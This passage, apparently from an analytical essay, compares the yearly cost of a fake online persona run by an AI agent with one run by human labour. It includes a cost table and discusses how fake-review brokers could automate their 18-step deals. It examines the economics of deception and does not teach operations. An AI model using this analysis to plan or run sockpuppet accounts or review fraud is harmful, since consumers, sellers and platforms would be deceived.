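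Token prices matter more for agents than for text generators, because an agent has to read a conversation before it can join in. Suppose the persona's agent processes 20,000 tokens for each of its 520 posts, and a person supervises it for ten minutes a week, at a cost of $87 a year. At GPT-4's 2023 price, the tokens would cost $624 and the persona $713 a year, 32 percent less than with human labour. Musser notes that GPT-3.5 was 30 times cheaper than GPT-4. At that price, the tokens would cost about $21 and the persona about $110, 89 percent less than with human labour.

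| Persona for a year | Human labour | Agent at GPT-4's 2023 price | Agent at a thirtieth of that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and running the account | $1,040 | None | None |
| Supervision | None | $87 | $87 |
| Model use | None | $624 | $21 |
| Accounts | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| Total | $1,042 | $713 | $110 |

Review brokers could use agents too. *The Fault in the Stars* (Oak and Shafiq, 2021), the study that described the "jennies", divides a typical deal into 18 steps. Writing the review is only one of them, and many of the others involve sending messages and passing screenshots between the recruit and the seller. The brokers' files included training slides, video tutorials and rankings of the staff who had earned the largest bonuses.

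An agent that did all of this work could save up to the $5 fee that EcomCrew paid. For the economists' $25 product, that would cut the total from $24.37 to $19.37, or by 21 percent. This is several times what a text generator could save. No broker is publicly known to have done this.
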